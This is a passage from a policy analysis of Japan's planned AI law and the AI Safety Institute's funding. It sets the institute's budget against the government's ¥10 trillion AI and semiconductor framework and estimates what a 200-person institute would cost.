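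| Wider role for AISI | The law defines new tasks for the institute | Depends on the final bill |

The government outlined the bill on 27 November and wants to finish it early and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Jiji Press thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The outline did not set a submission date or the size of the penalties.

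Providers would have to make their models refuse questions about cyberattack methods and biological weapons, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by IT之家. They would also have to prevent an AI system from breaking into another company's servers on its own. If their measures were inadequate, the government would recommend changes, then issue an order, and finally impose a penalty. People and companies that only use AI would not face penalties.

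The bill would therefore punish defiance rather than poor safety itself. The working group calls these penalties "indirect" and opposes punishing companies directly for how they develop or use AI. Indirect penalties are easier to defend while nobody can define exactly how safe a model should be. But a careless provider could avoid them by fixing each problem after the government found it, so the law would work only if the government found problems quickly.

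### Which AI would it cover?

The outline would cover AI services that people in Japan use to some extent and that are capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or an attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would apply to foreign providers too. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

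The working group has not set the level of capability. In its papers, it compares two foreign rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶, ten times as many. A computation threshold is clear, and a developer can check it before training starts.

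Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the computation threshold. Members of the group therefore suggested also measuring what models can do. If the law used such a measure, someone would have to test every important new model, and AISI would be the obvious choice. It already has two evaluations of hacking ability, but it would need similar tests for biological and chemical weapons and for AI agents that act on their own.

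Enforcement abroad is another problem. Members worried that if Japan could not enforce the rules against foreign companies, the burden would fall on domestic ones. A large American provider with an office and customers in Japan has good reasons to obey an order, but an anonymous developer of an open-weight model may have none, and people can keep using copies of the model regardless. In such cases, AISI's tests could still help the government warn users and prepare defences.

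### Could AISI do this work?

The bill would change AISI's relationship with the companies it tests. AISI now works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements, and a bad test result has no legal consequences. Under the bill, the same result could lead to an order. Companies might then share less voluntarily and wait for a formal request, or they might share more because early cooperation could help them avoid an order.

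AISI would need stricter rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The working group wants to protect companies' trade secrets, which could include how a model works and how its safeguards fail. AISI researchers who also work for a company should not see a competitor's confidential records, so AISI would have to exclude them from some of its most important work or hire more people who work only for AISI.

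If the Diet passed the bill in 2027 and it took effect soon afterwards, the government could gain the power to issue orders before AISI could reliably test everything they cover, because AISI has until FY2028 to carry out its planned misuse evaluations. The government could save time by phasing in the duties, relying on foreign institutes' results or paying outside laboratories, but it would still need people in Japan who could judge whether the results were right.

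## How large is the gap when comparable spending is compared?

The government budgeted about 360 times as much for the framework as for AISI from the FY2024 supplementary budget through the draft FY2026 budget. Within AI spending, it budgeted about 33 times as much for creating AI as for making it trustworthy in its two latest budgets. Both ratios are far below the 26,000 from dividing ¥10 trillion by ¥380 million. Both also depend on how officials classify projects.

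### The framework compared with AISI

The simplest correction is to compare annual figures. The framework's ¥10 trillion covers seven fiscal years, FY2024 to FY2030, and averages about ¥1,429 billion ($8.9 billion) a year.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | ¥10,000 billion ÷ ¥0.38 billion | 26,000 |
| Average year of the framework and AISI's FY2024 supplementary money | ¥1,429 billion ÷ ¥0.38 billion | 3,800 |
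| Average year of the framework and AISI's FY2025 supplementary money | ¥1,429 billion ÷ ¥8.8 billion | 160 |
| Budgeted: FY2024 supplementary and FY2025 initial | ¥1,796 billion ÷ ¥0.38 billion | 4,700 |
| Budgeted: FY2025 supplementary and FY2026 draft | ¥1,471 billion ÷ ¥8.8 billion | 170 |
| Budgeted: all four budgets | ¥3,266 billion ÷ ¥9.18 billion | 360 |

The last three rows are the most useful because they compare money from the same budgets. A supplementary budget and the initial budget after it pay for roughly the same period. The Ministry of Finance also combines them, and its total for the framework is about ¥1.5 trillion for the latest pair. The ratio fell from 4,700 to 170 in a year, almost entirely because AISI's supplementary money grew.

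The ratio of 360 is probably a little too high, because it leaves out whatever AISI receives from IPA's regular operating grant. If that were ¥500 million a year, the ratio would be about 320.

The state may recover some of the ¥10 trillion, since ¥4 trillion of it is for share purchases and loan guarantees. Without that ¥4 trillion, the framework averages ¥857 billion a year, or 97 times AISI's ¥8.8 billion. That ratio is a lower limit because it treats the shares and guarantees as costing nothing, which would be wrong if Rapidus failed.

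Another objection is that many of the chips will have little to do with AI. TSMC's first Kumamoto plant is an example, though its grant predates the framework. But the gap is wide even when the comparison includes only the domestic AI model for robots and other machines, the one large item that is certainly for AI. Its ¥387.3 billion for FY2026 is 44 times AISI's ¥8.8 billion.

The ratio of 160 also has a flaw that makes the gap look too small, because AISI's ¥8.8 billion is not a yearly budget. Spread over the 15 months of METI's schedule, it comes to about ¥7 billion a year, and the ratio rises to about 200. What happens over the whole framework depends on later budgets:

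- If AISI gets no more supplementary money, its known total stays at ¥9.18 billion, and the full ¥10 trillion is about 1,100 times as much.
- If the government provides ¥8.8 billion every fiscal year from FY2025 to FY2030, AISI's total reaches about ¥53 billion, and the ratio is about 190.

### AI spending alone

Removing the chip factories gives a fairer test of the government's priorities within AI. The Cabinet Office sorts the ministries' AI projects under headings for the AI Strategy Headquarters, and four of its tables allow a comparison:

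| Budget | Developing AI | Making AI safe or trustworthy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 initial budget | ¥178.0 billion for "innovation" | ¥0.6 billion for safety | 300 |
| FY2026 requests, summer 2025 | ¥91.0 billion for research and development | ¥3.6 billion for ensuring AI is appropriate | 25 |
| FY2025 supplementary budget | ¥360.5 billion for "creating AI" | ¥24.0 billion for making AI trustworthy | 15 |
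| FY2026 initial budget | ¥455.9 billion for "creating AI" | ¥1.1 billion for making AI trustworthy | 410 |

The ratio of AI and semiconductor support to AISI funding is 15 in the FY2025 supplementary budget and 410 in the FY2026 initial budget. Both ratios use official figures from the same winter, but neither is a good guide to the government's priorities. The 15 is unusually low because the supplementary budget includes a one-off ¥8.8 billion for AISI. The initial budget includes ¥387.3 billion for an AI model, without which the 410 would fall to 62.

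The ratio of 25 in the requests is too low for a different reason. METI had left its amount for AI and chips blank, so the Cabinet Office could not include it in the ¥91.0 billion. Adding the money that the model later received would raise the ratio to about 130. The ratio of 25 is based on requests for one budget and the ratio of 15 on the contents of another, under different headings, so the drop doesn't show that safety was catching up.

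Combining the last two budgets in the table avoids most of these problems. Together they allocated ¥816.4 billion ($5.1 billion) to creating AI and ¥25.1 billion ($156 million) to making it trustworthy, a ratio of 33 to 1. Trustworthy AI received 2.7% of all the AI spending the Cabinet Office counted in them. Without the funding for the AI model, the ratio would be 17 to 1.

### What the headings contain

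The headings cover more than their names suggest. In the FY2025 initial budget, "innovation" included ¥18.1 billion for supercomputers and ¥10.0 billion for research on a more autonomous combat drone. The drone research alone was allocated almost 17 times as much as the whole safety heading. "Innovation" also included training people and helping ministries use AI, which makes it broader than the later "creating AI" heading.

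Reclassifying one project can more than halve the ratio. The education ministry had ¥820 million in FY2025 for research on making generative AI transparent and reliable, which the Cabinet Office counted as innovation. Counting it as safety would cut that year's ratio from 300 to about 125. The Cabinet Office classified this research as safety from FY2026, so part of the apparent growth in safety spending comes from this reclassification.

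The ¥24.0 billion in the FY2025 supplementary budget appears to consist of these items:

| Project | Amount | Closely related to testing or understanding AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of AISI | ¥8.8 billion | Yes |
| Help for Southeast Asian countries with AI rules, technology and training | Up to ¥8.05 billion | Only partly |
| Research on transparent and reliable generative AI | ¥4.69 billion | Yes |
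| Technology against false information online | Up to ¥2.4 billion | Only partly |
| Support for the Hiroshima AI Process | ¥0.04 billion | No |

The two "up to" amounts belong to larger programmes, and the Cabinet Office doesn't say how much of each is for AI. With both counted in full, the five items add up to ¥23.98 billion, almost exactly the total for the heading. The table also lists safety rules for robots and other physical AI, but the five items already account for almost all of the total, which suggests that AISI's ¥8.8 billion includes the funding for these rules.

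A stricter definition of safety would count only AISI and the education ministry's research, worth ¥13.5 billion. "Creating AI" received 27 times as much in that supplementary budget.

A broader definition of safety work would include some projects that the Cabinet Office listed under "creating AI". One covers a method for testing the safety of self-driving cars. Another is a communications ministry project to prepare data for trustworthy AI and build a platform for evaluating AI. The order of the figures in the table suggests that the communications ministry project received ¥38.3 billion ($238 million), more than four times AISI's ¥8.8 billion. If that whole project counted as safety work, the ratio for the supplementary budget would drop from 15 to about 5.

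That is probably too generous, because data for training Japanese models could easily account for most of the cost. But it means AISI may not be the largest public buyer of AI evaluation in Japan. For the latest pair of budgets, the ratio is about 57 under the strict definition, 33 under the Cabinet Office's classification, and 12 under the generous definition.

### Safety work outside AISI

Other research institutes do much of Japan's work on AI safety, so AISI's budget understates the national effort. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) is at the centre of the education ministry's research on transparent and reliable AI. That research received ¥4.69 billion in the supplementary budget and about ¥0.8 billion in the initial FY2026 budget. Its combined funding is more than 60% of AISI's ¥8.8 billion. Together with about ¥0.1 billion for studies under the AI Promotion Act, the funding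 for AISI and this research totals ¥14.4 billion. The framework received about 100 times as much in the same two budgets.

NICT, the communications research institute, is probably involved in the evaluation platform, because it belongs to the communications ministry and works with AISI on new evaluation techniques. The published budget doesn't name recipients, so none of the ¥38.3 billion can safely be assigned to NICT.

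Funding for AIST, the industrial research institute, is the easiest to count twice. In a January 2026 plan, METI described a robot-safety project that it funds through two grants, one to IPA for AISI and one to AIST, but didn't say how much each receives. The Cabinet Office's ¥8.8 billion figure for AISI already includes AIST's commission, so adding an AIST budget would probably count the same research again.

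The two parts are closely connected. AISI's working group chose to examine a robot that takes and delivers orders in a café and a small self-driving vehicle on public roads that a person supervises remotely. The group plans to look at collisions, unwanted contact and psychological risks to people nearby. AIST is to develop the evaluation methods and try them on four AI products or services by March 2027. Two will help people in daily life, and two will be robots that work alongside people. AIST then gives its reports to AISI.

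Some safety work appears in neither budget table under a recognisable name. Slides from the agriculture ministry (MAFF) describe a prize contest for AI developers with a category for finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. Each of the contest's three categories had a prize fund of ¥210 million to ¥350 million. The organisers planned to replace these categories in FY2026 with contests on labour shortages and on training model developers, so the safety prize may have been offered only once.

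Ministries and other public bodies also write their own guidance, and Japan AISI lists 12 of these documents, including rules for responsible AI in defence equipment and AIST's 2020 guidelines on machine learning quality. The time officials spend on this work is rarely budgeted separately. Total spending on AI safety is therefore higher than ¥14.4 billion, though probably not by enough to change the overall comparison.

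The FY2027 budget could do more to change the gap. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office requested ¥100.9 billion ($627 million) for a new programme on field-specific AI, which includes evaluating the safety and risks of high-performance AI and building systems for sharing data. The request doesn't split the money between these purposes. If a tenth went to safety evaluation, it would exceed AISI's entire ¥8.8 billion, but that money might not go to AISI.

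The Cabinet Office also requested ¥449 million for its expert panel on AI and related studies, up from ¥91 million in FY2026. The money would cover investigations under the AI Promotion Act, the revision of the Act and an international AI summit. Because these figures are only requests and METI's share for AI and chips is still unknown, any ratio for FY2027 would be guesswork.

### Why a large ratio may be reasonable

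Building chip factories costs more than employing AI evaluators. One extreme ultraviolet machine, like the one Rapidus received in 2024, costs well over $100 million (¥16 billion), which is more than AISI's whole expansion, and a factory needs several. Spending as much on an institute as on a chip plant would not improve AI testing.

Comparison with the United States shows that a high ratio proves little. In an average year, the US CHIPS Act provided about 1,050 times as much as the country's AI centre receives. Japan's framework provides 160 times as much as AISI in an average year while AISI's ¥8.8 billion lasts. When AISI had only ¥380 million, the ratio was 3,800. Japan's gap was therefore much wider than that of the United States and is now much narrower, at least temporarily.

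Japan also develops few of the most advanced models. Private investors put $0.93 billion into AI in Japan in 2024 and $109.1 billion in the United States, according to figures that the Cabinet Office took from the *AI Index Report 2025*. If the need for public testing depended only on how much AI a country develops, Japan would need only a very small institute. Japan already spends generously by this measure, since private AI investment there was 17 times AISI's ¥8.8 billion, while in the United States it was about 10,900 times the US centre's yearly budget.

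But people in Japan face risks from the models they use, wherever those models are developed. The share of individuals using generative AI rose from 9% in the government's FY2023 survey to 27% in its FY2024 survey. In the later survey, 55% of companies used it in their work. A foreign model could give dangerous medical advice in Japanese or help criminals attack a Japanese hospital.

### Could Japan rely on its partners?

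Relying on partners would work best for tests whose results are the same everywhere. The UK AI Security Institute has published an evaluation of the hacking ability of open-weight models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Japan's AISI also tested. In the UK evaluation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Japan could have used these results instead of running its own test, and spent the time on something the UK institute had not examined.

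Countries can also share the cost of research. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the British and Canadian institutes announced a joint fund of about ¥3 billion in July 2025 for research on keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Japan might achieve more by contributing to such a fund than by running a separate programme, because few researchers have the necessary skills.

This argument has limits, because British and American testers have little reason to check how a model answers Japanese patients or whether it follows Japanese rules for robots. They may also keep their most sensitive results secret. Even when they share a finding, someone in Japan must decide whether it applies to the version of the model that Japanese companies use.

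Partners can also change their priorities. ABC News reported that the American centre has stopped publishing its research. A Japanese institute that had planned to rely on that research would now have to do the work itself or go without.

*Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026), a draft paper by the education ministry (MEXT), argues more broadly for domestic expertise. The ministry considers it extremely important for Japan to be able to understand AI and do research independently while ensuring that AI is safe and reliable. It connects this to "strategic autonomy", the ability to act without depending on other countries. The government justifies Rapidus in much the same way. If the risk of depending on foreign chips justifies spending trillions of yen, it is hard to argue that depending on foreign safety tests carries no risk.

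Japan could sensibly use its partners' results on general dangers, repeat a few tests to check them, and do most of the work on Japanese-language models and robots itself. That would require fewer people than the British institute has, but probably more than AISI's current 30.

### Why the gap still matters

Some evaluation costs are the same however few models a country develops. A test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons needs specialists to write it, secure ways to handle the answers and enough computing power to repeat it. Preparing that test costs roughly the same whether Japan has one developer or 50, so the absolute amount AISI can spend matters more than its ratio to the framework.

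A rough calculation shows why ¥380 million was too little. Suppose AISI wants to test an open-weight model as an agent. It gives the model 500 tasks and runs each ten times, since results vary. Each run takes two hours on eight advanced AI processors, rented at ¥500 ($3.11) per processor per hour. The test uses 80,000 processor hours and costs ¥40 million ($249,000). AISI's ¥380 million would pay for nine such tests, with almost nothing left for staff.

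With ¥8.8 billion, AISI should now be able to afford the computing power for tests of this kind. Its shortage of staff is harder to solve, because someone has to design the tasks, notice when a model has failed for an irrelevant reason and explain the results to ministers. Access to unreleased models is harder still to get, because developers can refuse it regardless of AISI's budget. Money would help indirectly by paying for secure premises and for experts whose findings developers would value.

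The framework will also increase how much testing Japan needs. Someone will have to test the SoftBank group's state-funded model, and foreign institutes won't necessarily do it. AISI's entire ¥8.8 billion, which also has to cover guides, benchmarks, AI agents and foreign models, is only 2.3% of that project's first-year funding.

The government's argument that safety work will encourage people to use AI is weaker, at least for individuals. Among people in Japan who didn't use generative AI, about 40% said they had no need for it and 39% said they didn't know how to use it, according to survey results in the Cabinet Office's March 2026 slides. Fewer than 4% seem to have named worries about leaks, security or safety, so better testing would give most of these people no new reason to start.

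The case is stronger for companies. In an IPA survey cited in the same slides, Japanese companies were more anxious about the risks of generative AI than American and German ones, and saw less benefit from it. A hospital or manufacturer that worries about false answers could use evidence from a trusted evaluator. But it would still need to see a practical benefit, which AISI can't provide.

### What would a 200-person AISI cost?

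An institute of the size that Takaichi wants would cost about ¥11 billion ($68 million) a year, or 0.8% of the framework's average annual amount. This estimate rests on the following assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 technical experts at ¥30 million each and 80 others at ¥15 million, including insurance and offices | ¥4.8 billion |
| Computing | 500 advanced AI processors, rented all year at ¥500 an hour each | ¥2.2 billion |
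| Outside research, test data and software | Less than half of what AISI can now spend in a year | ¥3.0 billion |
| Secure premises, fees for using models, and travel | Round figure | ¥1.0 billion |
| **Total** | | **¥11.0 billion** |

The average cost per employee is ¥24 million ($149,000), which assumes that AISI can pay more than ordinary civil-service salaries. Outside contracts are smaller than they are today because a larger institute could build more of its own tests.

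The estimate is most sensitive to spending on computing and contracts. If both doubled, the total would be about ¥16 billion, or 1.1% of the framework's annual average. It would be about ¥7 billion, or 0.5%, if both halved, other costs fell to ¥0.5 billion and each employee cost ¥20 million. The British institute's budget of roughly ¥12.9 billion falls inside this range.

Spending ¥11 billion a year from FY2027 to FY2030 would total ¥44 billion, or 0.44% of the ¥10 trillion framework. AISI would struggle to spend that much well, because it would have only 100 staff in FY2028 under the current roadmap.

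Even if AISI grew to 200 people, the framework would still have about 130 times as much money as the institute in an average year, little changed from 160 times today. Yet AISI would have more than six times as many people and could plan beyond the next budget. A government that wanted better evaluation would therefore do better to set a target for staff numbers and provide stable funding than to aim for a particular ratio.

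The British government announced plans in October 2026 to expand its institute's funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). If Japan's institute takes several years to reach 200 people, it may match the British institute's 2025 size but still be well behind the British institute by then.
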